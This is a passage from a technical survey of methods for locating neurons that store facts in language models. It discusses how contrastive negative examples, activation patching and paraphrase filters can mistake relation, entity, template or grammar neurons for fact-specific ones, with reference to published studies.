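The answer neuron passes every contrast in the table, with a higher score than the fact neuron. If the researcher scores each prompt for its own answer, only a different fact with the answer "Paris", such as "The Eiffel Tower is in ___", can rule it out. The answer neuron would score about 0.35 there too, while the fact neuron should score close to zero. EleutherAI's worked example includes the Eiffel Tower among its positive prompts, which makes answer neurons more likely to be selected.

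When Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) built the dataset for *Summing Up The Facts*, they avoided "The Eiffel Tower is in" because both "Paris" and "France" are correct. Adding "the city of" solves that problem. But the tower is also closely tied to France, so the prompt might activate a neuron that links France with Paris, and the researcher wants to keep that neuron. "Oscar Wilde died in the city of ___" has the same answer and a weaker link to France, but it works only if the model knows where he died.

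Whether to remove answer neurons from the set depends on the purpose. Silencing one would make "Paris" less likely in every sentence, so it is a poor target for someone who wants to change a single fact. But the model may be unable to produce the answer without such neurons, and the set may have much less effect once they are removed.

### Neurons that follow a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for relation neurons on purpose. They studied the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive, a person's mother and a star's constellation. They used many different subjects in the positive prompts for each relation and drew four times as many negative prompts at random from the other 11 relations. This reverses the search for a single fact, since the positive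 prompts now have the relation in common.

They averaged each neuron's activation over the words of a prompt and used average precision to measure how well this average separated the positive prompts from the negative ones. Average precision reaches 1 when every positive prompt activates the neuron more strongly than every negative one. For each relation, they took the 3,000 neurons with the highest values. That is about 0.36% of the 835,584 candidates in the smaller model, because they counted more units as neurons than is usual, including the outputs of the feed-forward layers.

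This selection uses only activations, so the chosen neurons may not affect the answers. To test whether they do, Liu and colleagues set the 3,000 neurons to zero and asked the model about 50 facts per relation whose subjects had not appeared in the selection prompts. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, whereas zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The effect varied widely across relations. In the smaller model, zeroing just 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after zeroing 50,000.

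Neurons tied to particular subjects cannot explain these drops, because the held-out subjects were new. Answer neurons might explain part of them. The split separated subjects but not answers, and the number of instruments is limited, so the same instruments almost certainly appeared on both sides. A neuron that promotes a common instrument would then look like a relation neuron. Liu and colleagues suspect that the constellation and instrument relations are so sensitive because they have few distinct answers.

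The neurons might instead respond to English phrases such as "The CEO of". The researchers translated the held-out prompts into five other languages and silenced the neurons they had found with English prompts. Accuracy usually fell in those languages too, which counts against this explanation. One exception was in the larger model, where silencing the neurons for a landmark's country destroyed the relation in English but not in German.

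The overlaps between relations show how much the choice of negatives matters. In the smaller model, the sets for "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, partly because the prompts for both relations were about many of the same celebrities. Also, only some of the negatives for "mother" were about fathers, so a neuron that responds to any question about parents would still separate the mother prompts from most of the negatives. To find neurons specific to mothers, a researcher would have to use mainly prompts about fathers as negatives.

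The sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position shared 297 neurons, whereas two random sets of 3,000 would share about 11. Some of the overlap between relations seems to come from the type of subject. In the larger model, the neurons Liu and colleagues found for the concept "company" overlapped noticeably with those for a company's chief executive. Detecting a neuron that responds to companies in general takes another question about companies, such as where they have their headquarters, rather than prompts about people or stars.

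Silencing one relation's neurons often changed the answers for other relations, though not always in ways that the overlaps would predict:

- Silencing the neurons for "father" lowered accuracy on mothers.
- Silencing the neurons for an athlete's sport lowered accuracy on playing positions in both models, but the reverse did not happen.
- Silencing the neurons for constellations lowered accuracy on the continents of landmarks in both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve location.
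- Silencing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved accuracy on company headquarters in both models.
- Silencing the neurons for a landmark's country improved accuracy on its continent in the smaller model and lowered it in the larger one.

The neurons also depend on one another. The smaller model still answered 103 held-out prompts correctly with 1,000 neurons silenced, but not with 3,000. When Liu and colleagues silenced only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model failed on just 25 of those prompts. A score computed for one neuron at a time could therefore miss relation neurons that matter mainly as a group, and a negative example would then not reveal them.

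### Neurons that follow an entity

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, kept the subject and varied the relation, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues did. They use prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and record activations at the last word-piece of the name. They call the neurons they are looking for "entity cells", after an old idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother.

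They first compare each activation with the neuron's average over 399 general prompts and express the difference in standard deviations, written z. A neuron's score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The score favours neurons that are both strongly and consistently active. A neuron with z-values of 8 and 10 on two prompts has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. One with values of 4 and 20 has a higher mean, 12, but its standard deviation is 8, so it scores only 18. Yona and colleagues say that they used two prompts per entity and that this can make the choice of neuron unstable.

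The researchers applied the method to 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities and took the top neuron for each. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The researchers then multiplied each neuron's activation by a negative number, a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. When they did this to the Barack Obama neuron, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective effect.

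Activating the neuron also worked, though less reliably. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the model an average of many entities' internal vectors at that position, and set the neuron to the value it normally has for the missing entity. They did this on 109 questions for which the right answer was among the model's top five next words when the name was present. With the right neuron, the answer returned to the top five for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity and acknowledge that this may inflate the result.

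The neurons seem to respond to more than the spelling of a name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron, "FBI" shared one with its full form, and "Paris" shared one across several languages. But in the full list of neurons, Madrid also shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues read the activations at that word, so some of these neurons may respond to a word rather than a particular entity.

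The evidence is much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Neurons that pass the suppression test, of 200 | Of these, entities that pass the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, the suppression also affected the control entity. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, so the neurons are stable within one model line. But some models may not have one neuron per well-known entity.

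If some neurons are active for France whatever the question, a Germany prompt cannot filter them out, because they are not active for Germany. A second question about France can, but how well it works depends on word order. Most current language models process text from left to right. In "France has the capital city of ___" and "France has the official language of ___", "France" comes first, so every neuron has the same activation at that position in both prompts. If the researcher starts the attribution from the activations on the language prompt, every neuron at "France" therefore gets a score of zero. In "The capital of France is ___", the relation comes before "France" and can influence the activations there.

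### When the answer is a sum of separate parts

The interaction finds neurons that respond to France and "capital of" together. There may be few of them, because a model can get the right answer by adding the outputs of components that each respond to only one of the two. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this in the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used 106 prompts on ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and split each possible answer's logit into the direct contributions of the model's components.

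Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, promoted words connected with the subject whatever the question. For example, they promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads promoted many countries after "in the country of", whichever landmark the prompt mentioned. A third group did both. The feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt mostly promoted the whole range of possible answers to the relation without favouring the right one.

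Chughtai and colleagues estimate that 18% of the right answer's logit came from subject heads, 24% from relation heads, 27% from heads that acted as both, and 30% from feed-forward layers. These figures leave out some components that lowered the logit. Blocking any one of the four contributions made the model clearly worse at predicting the answer.

Suppose one part of the model adds 2 to the logit of every capital, and another adds 2 to every word connected with France, including "Paris" and "French". "Paris" gets 4, while "Berlin" and "French" get 2 each. Other things being equal, "Paris" is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as either of them. The model can name the capital of France, yet neither part is specific to that fact. If the researcher scores both parts in logits, the interaction is zero for both, and the search finds nothing.

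An empty result could therefore mean that no neuron is specific to the fact, even if the model knows the fact and the researcher chose the right negatives. In that case, loosening the threshold until some neurons appear would only bring back relation and entity neurons.

A subject part can also be mistaken for a fact neuron. Suppose a neuron promotes "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions France, whatever the question, but does nothing for "French". If the researcher scores each prompt for its own answer, this neuron gets a positive score only on the prompt about France's capital, just like the fact neuron in the table. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to score "Paris" on the prompt about France's language, where a fact neuron should have no effect.

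The evidence for additive recall is too weak to rule out fact neurons. Chughtai and colleagues studied only the direct effect of whole feed-forward layers on the answer, and only at the last position. They expect individual neurons to have a narrower range than a whole layer. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the separation was less clean because relation heads often favoured the right answer after picking up information about the subject from earlier words. In BERT, two facts of the same relation shared only about 30% of their refined neurons, which doesn't fit the idea that nearly all feed-forward neurons at the blank serve the relation as a whole.

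### Swapping the subject or adding noise to it

A researcher could make "France" unreadable to the model instead of looking for a second country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the two approaches. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its activations. It then runs the model on an altered prompt and replaces some of its activations with the stored ones. If this makes "Paris" more likely, the restored activations carry information that the alteration removed.

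Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt either by swapping the subject for another, such as "The Colosseum", or by adding large random numbers to the vectors that represent the subject. For factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise made the middle feed-forward layers look more important, with a peak effect two to five times as high as with swapping.

One likely reason is that noise removes more information. After a swap from France to Germany, the model still represents the prompt as being about a country. Noise may remove even that, so a layer that detects countries in general is counted as helping to restore the answer. This would mislead someone looking for neurons specific to France, and a swap avoids the problem.

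Zhang and Nanda give another reason to prefer swaps: such noise never appeared in the model's training, so it may make the model behave abnormally. They tested this in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to ___". Certain attention heads normally directed 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% and 21%. The researchers call this evidence tentative. Noise also does not always exaggerate the peaks, since swaps gave sharper ones for addition and subtraction in another model. They recommend using noise only when no suitable replacement exists for a swap.

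Their experiments with names also confirm that the components they find depend on which word they change. When they changed only the second "John", they missed at least two of the three heads that are known to copy the right name into the answer. When they replaced the first two names instead, most versions of the method found all three. They therefore advise trying several changes.

### Choosing negatives in practice

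Experiments need to use only facts that the model knows. Liu and colleagues dropped the prompts that Llama 2 got wrong, and Chughtai and colleagues kept only facts whose answer was among the model's top ten words. This requirement is harder to meet for the interaction, which takes four facts. If a model knew 70% of the facts in a collection, and knowing one didn't affect its chance of knowing another, it would know all four facts in only 24% of groups.

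A negative example is unsuitable if the model can answer it correctly by copying from the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues left out prompts such as "The Sydney Opera House is in the city of ___" because they expected the model to use a different mechanism there. "The capital of Luxembourg is ___" has the same problem. The model can repeat the country's name without using its neurons for capitals, so the contrast would wrongly keep those neurons. A prompt about the language of France is not ideal either, because "French" is so close to "France". A question about a French president would be better, if the model knows the answer.

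The two sentences should also have the same number of tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model reads. A researcher who transfers activations between sentences needs a counterpart for each position, and a longer name shifts every token after it. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts with the same length and different answers. Length matters less if the researcher only compares scores at the blank, but a neuron that is sensitive to position could still differ between prompts just because their lengths differ. Each answer should preferably be a single token, or at least begin with a token that identifies it, because most of these methods score only one token.

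One negative example is rarely enough. A sentence about Germany can expose a neuron that responds to the capitals of European countries, which a sentence about Japan cannot do. But the sentence about Germany would miss a neuron for the capitals of Romance-speaking countries, which a sentence about Italy or Spain would expose. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching with one pair, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but notes that researchers repeat the experiment over many pairs.

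The result also depends on how the researcher combines several negatives. Suppose a neuron scores 0.30 for France, 0.30 for Germany and zero for four countries outside Europe. Its average over the five negatives is only 0.06, so subtracting that average leaves 0.24, and the neuron looks almost specific to France. Subtracting the highest negative score instead leaves zero, but makes the result sensitive to a single unusual prompt. A reasonable compromise is to report the contrast with each negative separately and keep the neurons that score clearly higher for the target fact than for nearly all the negatives.

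Randomly chosen negatives can work when there are many. Liu and colleagues drew new random negatives in early trials and found nearly the same neurons for each relation. But they had hundreds of prompts per relation and were looking for thousands of neurons. With a single fact and a handful of refined neurons, replacing one country with another could easily change the result, so the researcher should repeat the search with different countries before trusting it.

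## How can a contrast pick out the template or the wording instead of the fact?

A contrast keeps any neuron that scores higher on the target prompts than on the negative ones, whatever the reason. The neuron may be responding to a template that appears only in the target prompts. Even when the templates match, the prompts contain different names and lead to different answers, and these names and answers may differ in how common they are or how many tokens they take up. Repeating the search with other countries does not help if every negative example differs from the target in the same unintended way.

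### When the templates do not match

Suppose all the positive prompts end in "is", such as "The capital of France is ___" and "France's capital is ___", and the negative example is "Germany's government sits in ___". A neuron that promotes names after a final "is" scores 0.30 on every positive prompt and zero on the negative one. It passes both the paraphrase filter and the contrast, although it would also score 0.30 on a prompt about Germany's capital that ended in "is".

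The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a researcher uses several templates for France but only one of them for Germany. Suppose a neuron scores zero in template A and 0.30 in template B, whatever the country. Its average for France over both templates is 0.15. If Germany appears only in template A, the neuron's average for Germany is zero, and subtracting it from the average for France leaves 0.15. If Germany appeared in both templates, the difference would be zero.

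The researcher can easily avoid this error by putting Germany into every template used for France and subtracting within each template before averaging. The separate differences also show whether a neuron responds more strongly to France in all the templates or only in one.

### What still differs in the same template

The most obvious remaining difference is the subject's name. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons that detect particular words in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, all in the first half of its layers. One of them detected "weather" with or without a capital letter. Over 80% of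 the detectors make the model less likely to predict the word they detect, which has little to do with recalling facts about it.

A neuron that detects the word "France" would be active on every France prompt and on no Germany prompt, so it would pass a same-template contrast if it had any effect on the answer. Unlike a search over all positions, the method Dai and colleagues use partly avoids this problem because it looks only at activations at the blank, whereas the detector is active at the word "France".

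The answers can also differ in how common they are. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe "token frequency neurons" in the last layer, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose such a neuron adds 0.1 times the logarithm, and "Paris" is 50 times as common as "Bern" in the training text. In any sentence, the neuron then adds 0.1 × ln 50 = 0.39 to the gap between the two logits, which multiplies the ratio of Paris's probability to Bern's by about 1.5. A negative example with a more common answer than "Paris" would reveal the neuron's effect, because the neuron would then lower the logit of "Paris" relative to that answer's.

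Using logits, as the previous sections recommended, reduces the influence of the model's confidence but doesn't remove it. Stolfo and colleagues also studied "entropy neurons", which make the model less confident by shrinking all the logits together, while hardly changing its preferred word. If the gap between the right answer and its rival would be 4.0 without such a neuron and is 3.6 with it, the neuron scores −0.4. On a prompt where the model is less sure, the gap might go from 1.0 to 0.9, for a score of −0.1. If the less certain fact is the target, subtracting the other prompt's score gives +0.3, and the neuron appears to favour the target fact. Requiring a positive score on the target prompt excludes this neuron.

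Names of different lengths can matter too, because they shift the positions of the words that follow. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that were active only within certain ranges of positions, whether the text was from an encyclopedia, mathematics or computer code. Some were active only at the first few positions, where the blank in a short factual prompt lies. The larger OPT models relied less on such position-dependent neurons.

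### Neurons for singular and plural

The search for refined neurons can also return neurons associated with grammar. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Dai and colleagues' search on BERT with sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" is right and "that" is wrong.

Niu and colleagues took 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", put each into 1,000 sentences, and searched for neurons that scored highly across those sentences, using the usual thresholds. The search found one neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", but for none with "these" or "those". It found another for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Both neurons are in the upper layers, where the search also finds neurons for facts. They also found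 that grammar and facts were about equally concentrated in a few neurons. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the search's output whether it has found a neuron for a fact.

Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words that were not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several". Most singular words became more likely. "Scattered" also became significantly less likely. English allows it with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it appears more often with plural nouns. "Any", "all" and "unified" showed smaller changes of the same kind. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Silencing it also rarely changed BERT's choice between the right and the wrong word.

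A neuron for the meaning "more than one" might have the same effect, since "scattered" usually describes several things. The evidence from "scattered" therefore counts against a strict grammatical rule, but it does not show that the neuron tracks only word statistics.

A contrast can select a neuron that responds to grammar instead of the fact whenever the target and the negatives differ in a grammatical feature. The risk is small for the capitals of France and Germany, because both country names are singular and neither takes an article. It is larger if the target is the capital of the Netherlands and the negatives are France, Germany and Japan. A neuron that responds to "the" before a country's name, or to names that look plural, would then help with the target and with none of the negatives. Adding the Philippines as a negative would rule that neuron out, because it would help there too.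 Gender can cause the same problem for facts about people, so if the target is a woman, at least one of the negatives should be too. More generally, each grammatical feature of the target prompt should appear in at least one negative.

### Neurons that score highly on almost every prompt

Negative examples can easily rule out the eight neurons that Balogh found in 16 to 19 of his 20 lists. His prompts had answers as different as Paris, Jupiter and Au, the symbol for gold, so almost any other fact would work as a negative. If a neuron is in 16 of the 20 lists, including the target's, 15 of the other 19 prompts would rule it out. One negative drawn at random from those 19 would do so 79% of the time, and three different negatives would all miss it only 0.4% of the time.

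A negative in the same template should work at least as well, because these neurons respond to very general features of text. Three of the eight are each active on 79% to 88% of tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia articles. One of these three is active on words such as "and" in the middle of a clause, and another on names, dates and currencies. "The capital of France is ___" and "The capital of Germany is ___" hardly differ in these features.

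Three more of the eight neurons belong to a group that makes the model more likely to predict words such as "the", "in" and "and". The neurons in this group are most active together when the model's next-word prediction is uncertain. Exclusion would still remove these three, but subtraction might leave part of their score unless the negative fact is about as easy for the model to predict as the target.

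Removing all eight would take out six or seven of the 20 neurons in a typical list and leave about 13, which may have nothing to do with the fact. Using 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons in the layer that he does not count as routing neurons. The right answer was among the ten tokens they promoted most for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. "Paris" came 6,092nd. He also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to another's, for five pairs of countries, and the probability of the first country's capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. He acknowledges that five pairs is a very small test. But if this layer holds little about capitals, a France–Germany contrast would still rank its neurons, and the highest-ranked ones would reflect some other difference between the sentences.

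Balogh's best-known figure is harder to interpret: silencing the top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. If all 20 had positive scores, silencing them together must have had the opposite effect from silencing each one alone. Alternatively, the top 20 may have included neurons with large negative scores, which work against the answer. Balogh's description fits both explanations. He attributes the rise to the push towards words such as "the", which would give a neuron a negative score. A search that accepts only positive scores would never have selected such neurons.

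Balogh also found this structure only in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, although he looked for it in the other 11. He predicts that deeper models have it in their last layer too, but has not tested this. Dai and colleagues' search covers every layer of BERT, and Balogh accepts that earlier layers may promote the right answer. His experiments give good reason to distrust high scores in a final layer, but much less reason to distrust refined neurons in earlier layers.

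### Do contrasts carry over to new material?

If a contrast picks out the intended neurons, they should still work on examples that weren't used to select them. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for "hallucination neurons", whose activity predicts that a model's answer will be false. These neurons aren't specific to any one fact, but researchers also find them by contrasting two groups of examples.

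Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six models trivia questions several times each and collected equal numbers of true and false answers. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output as the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones, using a method that gave a nonzero weight to fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Depending on the model, the classifier was right for 70% to 84% of trivia answers and 66% to 76% of answers to biomedical questions, which were not in its training data. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons did worse on both. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist, accuracy ranged from 97% down to 43%, and the model with the lowest score did better with random neurons.

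Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran a harder test with 1,000 questions from each of six domains: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and vulnerabilities in computer code. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one classifier per domain and tested each on all six. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 on the others. The trivia classifier fell from 0.861 on trivia to between 0.510 and 0.634 elsewhere.

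Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But their domains also differ in the form of the answers. The trivia questions are open, the finance task asks for the sentiment of a phrase, and the code task asks whether a program is vulnerable. Transfer was fairly good in both directions only between law and science, at 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both require structured reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions.

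In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) varied the subject but used only open questions. They tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia, biomedical questions and general questions from the web. Each dataset's classifier did better than guessing on the other two, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The trivia classifier scored higher on biomedical questions (0.868) than on trivia (0.811). A change of subject is therefore not enough to prevent transfer, which makes the form of the answer a more likely reason for the failures that Vaddi and Vaddi found. The comparison with Vaddi and Vaddi is not exact, because Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right or wrong in all ten attempts, and these are probably easier to tell apart.

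In one model, the code classifier did worse than chance on moral questions, with an AUROC of 0.210. It tended to rank true answers as more suspect than false ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons have opposite roles in the two domains. A neuron that responds to the word "yes" could have the same effect if the model's "yes" answers were usually wrong about code and usually right about morals. The contrast between true and false answers would then have selected a neuron for the word "yes", much as a contrast between France and Germany can select neurons for the word "Paris".

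Good transfer doesn't prove the search found the right neurons either. Cavus and colleagues' classifiers for biomedical and web questions had no neurons in common, yet the web classifier reached 0.809 on the biomedical questions. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with a neuron the method left out. When several neurons behave alike, this kind of classifier tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily and drop the others. Attribution scores treat each neuron separately, so they don't have this problem in the same form.

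Neurons that predict an error do not necessarily cause it. When Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the hallucination neurons in three models, the rate of false answers changed by only 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When Cavus and colleagues silenced them in Gemma, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, but silencing random neurons from the same layers also lowered it, to 48.2%. If hallucination neurons caused errors, silencing them should raise accuracy.

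### Checks for surface features

For a single fact, new templates and new spellings can replace new domains. Before trying them, it makes sense to shuffle the labels to check whether the contrast exceeds chance. For example, each of eight templates might have a France prompt and a Germany prompt. In each round, the researcher swaps the labels in a random selection of the templates, so that the Germany prompt counts as the target, then repeats the whole search and records the largest average difference for any neuron, ignoring its sign.

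Swapping the labels in all eight pairs only reverses the signs, so there are 128 distinct labellings, including the true one. Theeight pairs therefore give the true labels a 1 in 128 chance, or 0.8%, of producing the largest difference by luck. With four templates the chance is 1 in 8, so no result could be convincing. The test needs to compare the largest differences because about 369 of BERT's neurons would pass a test with a 1% error rate by luck alone. Cavus and colleagues point to earlier work in which classifiers trained on a model's activations did well even on random control tasks. However, a detector for the word "France" would easily pass this check because it does distinguish the two groups.

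To test whether neurons depend on the wording, the researcher selects them with six of the eight templates and silences them in the two held-out templates, for both France and Germany. If the probability of "Paris" falls about as much as in the first six, and that of "Berlin" is largely unaffected, the neurons do not depend on the wording used to select them. If the effect disappears, they may be template neurons. But BERT's predictions often differ between paraphrases, so the model may instead retrieve the fact differently in the new wording. The held-out templates should therefore produce correct predictions, and they should lack features that the others share, such as a final "is". Neurons for the relation or for France would also pass this check.

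Aliases and misspellings test whether neurons depend on the exact name. Yona and colleagues used them on entity neurons, and they would work equally well here. With "Frnace" in place of "France", the model receives different tokens, so a detector for the usual token should not activate. If silencing the refined neurons still makes "Paris" less likely, they respond to more than the spelling. Changing "France" to "FRANCE" is a weaker test, because one detector often covers several forms of a word. An alias such as "Holland" for the Netherlands is better, provided the model gives the same answer. "Burma" is risky as an alias for Myanmar, since older texts name Rangoon as its capital. If the effect disappears but the model still answers correctly, the neurons probably depend on the name as written.

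A placebo contrast measures how large a difference wording can produce when the fact stays the same. The researcher uses "The capital of France is ___" as the target and "France's capital is ___" as the negative example, then runs the usual calculation. Suppose ten neurons have a difference above 0.03 when the negative example is a prompt about Germany. If nine neurons pass that threshold in the placebo contrast, a difference of that size isn't evidence that a neuron is linked to the fact. If none do, wording probably doesn't explain the ten.

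This placebo is rather strict for a contrast within one template, where the wording around the name does not change. "The capital of Holland is ___" and "The capital of the Netherlands is ___" match such a contrast more closely, because they differ in the name, its length and its grammar but have the same answer. A neuron that turns up in both the placebo and the real contrast is suspect, but the researcher should not discard it automatically, because the model may use a genuine fact neuron with one wording and not with the other.

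## What happens when facts share neurons?

A detector for the word "France" can pass a contrast without carrying the fact. A contrast can also reject a neuron that does carry the fact, because other facts use it too. In BERT, two facts of the same relation share roughly 30% of their refined neurons. Set exclusion removes these shared neurons as too general to matter, but some may be part of how the model represents each fact.

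### More facts than neurons

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind QRNCA, gives a simple reason to expect facts to share neurons. Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons, or 239,616 neurons in total, and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens of text. Nobody knows how many facts it learned from them. But if every fact needed four neurons of its own, roughly the average in BERT, the model could store only about 60,000 facts, and storing that many would leave no neurons for grammar or anything else.

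This argument makes sharing very likely, but it doesn't mean that two facts must have the same set of neurons. A model can give each fact its own combination. Take an invented layer with four neurons, A to D, in which each fact uses two:

| Capital of | Neurons |
|---|---|
| France | A, B |
| Germany | A, C |
| Spain | A, D |
| Italy | B, C |
| Japan | B, D |
| Egypt | C, D |

The layer produces an answer only if both of that answer's neurons are active. A prompt about France activates A and B, which gives "Paris", while every other answer has at most one active neuron. Four neurons can therefore hold six facts, as long as the model needs only one fact at a time. If a prompt activated the neurons for France and Egypt together, all four would be active and the layer would produce all six answers.

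Researchers call this arrangement superposition. A layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. This works because few of the patterns occur together. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which very small networks represented many more features than they had neurons.

Set exclusion fails completely in the example. Using Germany as a negative example removes neuron A, using Japan removes neuron B, and no neurons are left for France, even though the layer holds the fact. In a real model, a neuron might serve the target fact and a random 1% of all other facts. One random negative example would rarely remove that neuron, but a hundred would remove it 63% of the time. An empty result therefore doesn't show that the model builds the answer from general parts, as in the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues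 describe. The fact may still have a unique combination of neurons, each of which also serves other facts.

### Different wordings, different neurons

The paraphrase filter assumes that a fact has the same neurons however the prompt words it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), from the same group, tested this in *Knowledge Localization* on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 27,610 facts from PARAREL. They searched for neurons separately for each paraphrase and then calculated a consistency score for each fact:

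$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one paraphrase}}{\text{number of neurons found for any paraphrase}}$$

If three paraphrases give the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}, two of the seven neurons recur, so the score is 0.29. The measure is lenient because it gives a positive score even though no neuron appears in all three sets. Chen and colleagues count a fact as inconsistent if its score is below 0.1, and they repeated the test with two other search methods.

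| Model | Inconsistent with Dai and colleagues' attribution method | Inconsistent with all three methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 77% |

Even the facts that passed in Llama 3 had an average score of only 0.16 with the attribution method.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. The sets for single paraphrases are coarse, so they contain many neurons that respond to the wording. Suppose a fact has eight paraphrases, and each set contains the same four fact neurons plus ten that appear in no other set. Only four of the 84 neurons recur, so the fact scores 0.05 and counts as inconsistent, even though the paraphrase filter would easily find its four neurons.

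The interventions are better evidence. Chen and colleagues took one paraphrase at a time and suppressed or boosted different sets of neurons. For inconsistent facts, the neurons found for that paraphrase strongly affected the answer's probability. The neurons found for the other paraphrases had much less effect, even when the researchers suppressed or boosted all of them together. The neurons common to all the other paraphrases had an especially weak effect, which is not surprising because sets that barely overlap share few neurons.

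Erasing a fact gave a similar result. In Llama 3, the researchers set the weights of one paraphrase's neurons to zero and measured how well the erasure carried over to the other paraphrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones.

Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons correspond to the wording of a question instead of to the fact, a hypothesis they call "query localization". Under this hypothesis, attention selects the neurons for the current wording. When they weakened the strongest attention scores on a prompt, the activations of that prompt's neurons fell considerably, while those of the neurons for the other paraphrases hardly changed.

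If this is right, the paraphrase filter favours the wrong neurons for many facts. It keeps relation neurons, which recur across paraphrases, and drops a neuron that retrieves "Paris" for only one wording. A negative example about Germany then removes the relation neurons too, leaving none. Chen and colleagues did not test BERT, the model for which Dai and colleagues designed the filter, so the problem may be smaller there.

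It would help to compare France with Germany inside each template first, which already removes the template neurons, and only then check which neurons recur. If each template yields different neurons and each set affects "Paris" in its own template, the model has several routes to the answer, and a filter that keeps only recurring neurons would hide them.

### Several sets for one fact

A fact may also have more than one set of neurons for the same wording. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that can replace each other. They call these "degenerate knowledge neurons", after the biological term for different structures that can perform the same function. Each may also serve facts that the other doesn't, so they are not simply spare copies.

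The search has three steps:

1. Find the fact's neurons with an attribution method.
2. Silence each neuron alone and keep those that barely lower the answer's probability.
3. Silence these neurons two at a time and keep the pairs that lower it a lot.

Testing only pairs saves a lot of computing, because ten neurons form 45 pairs but 1,023 groups of any size. Chen and colleagues found such pairs in BERT, GPT-2 and multilingual versions of both types of model. They report which layers the pairs are in, but not how far the probability fell.

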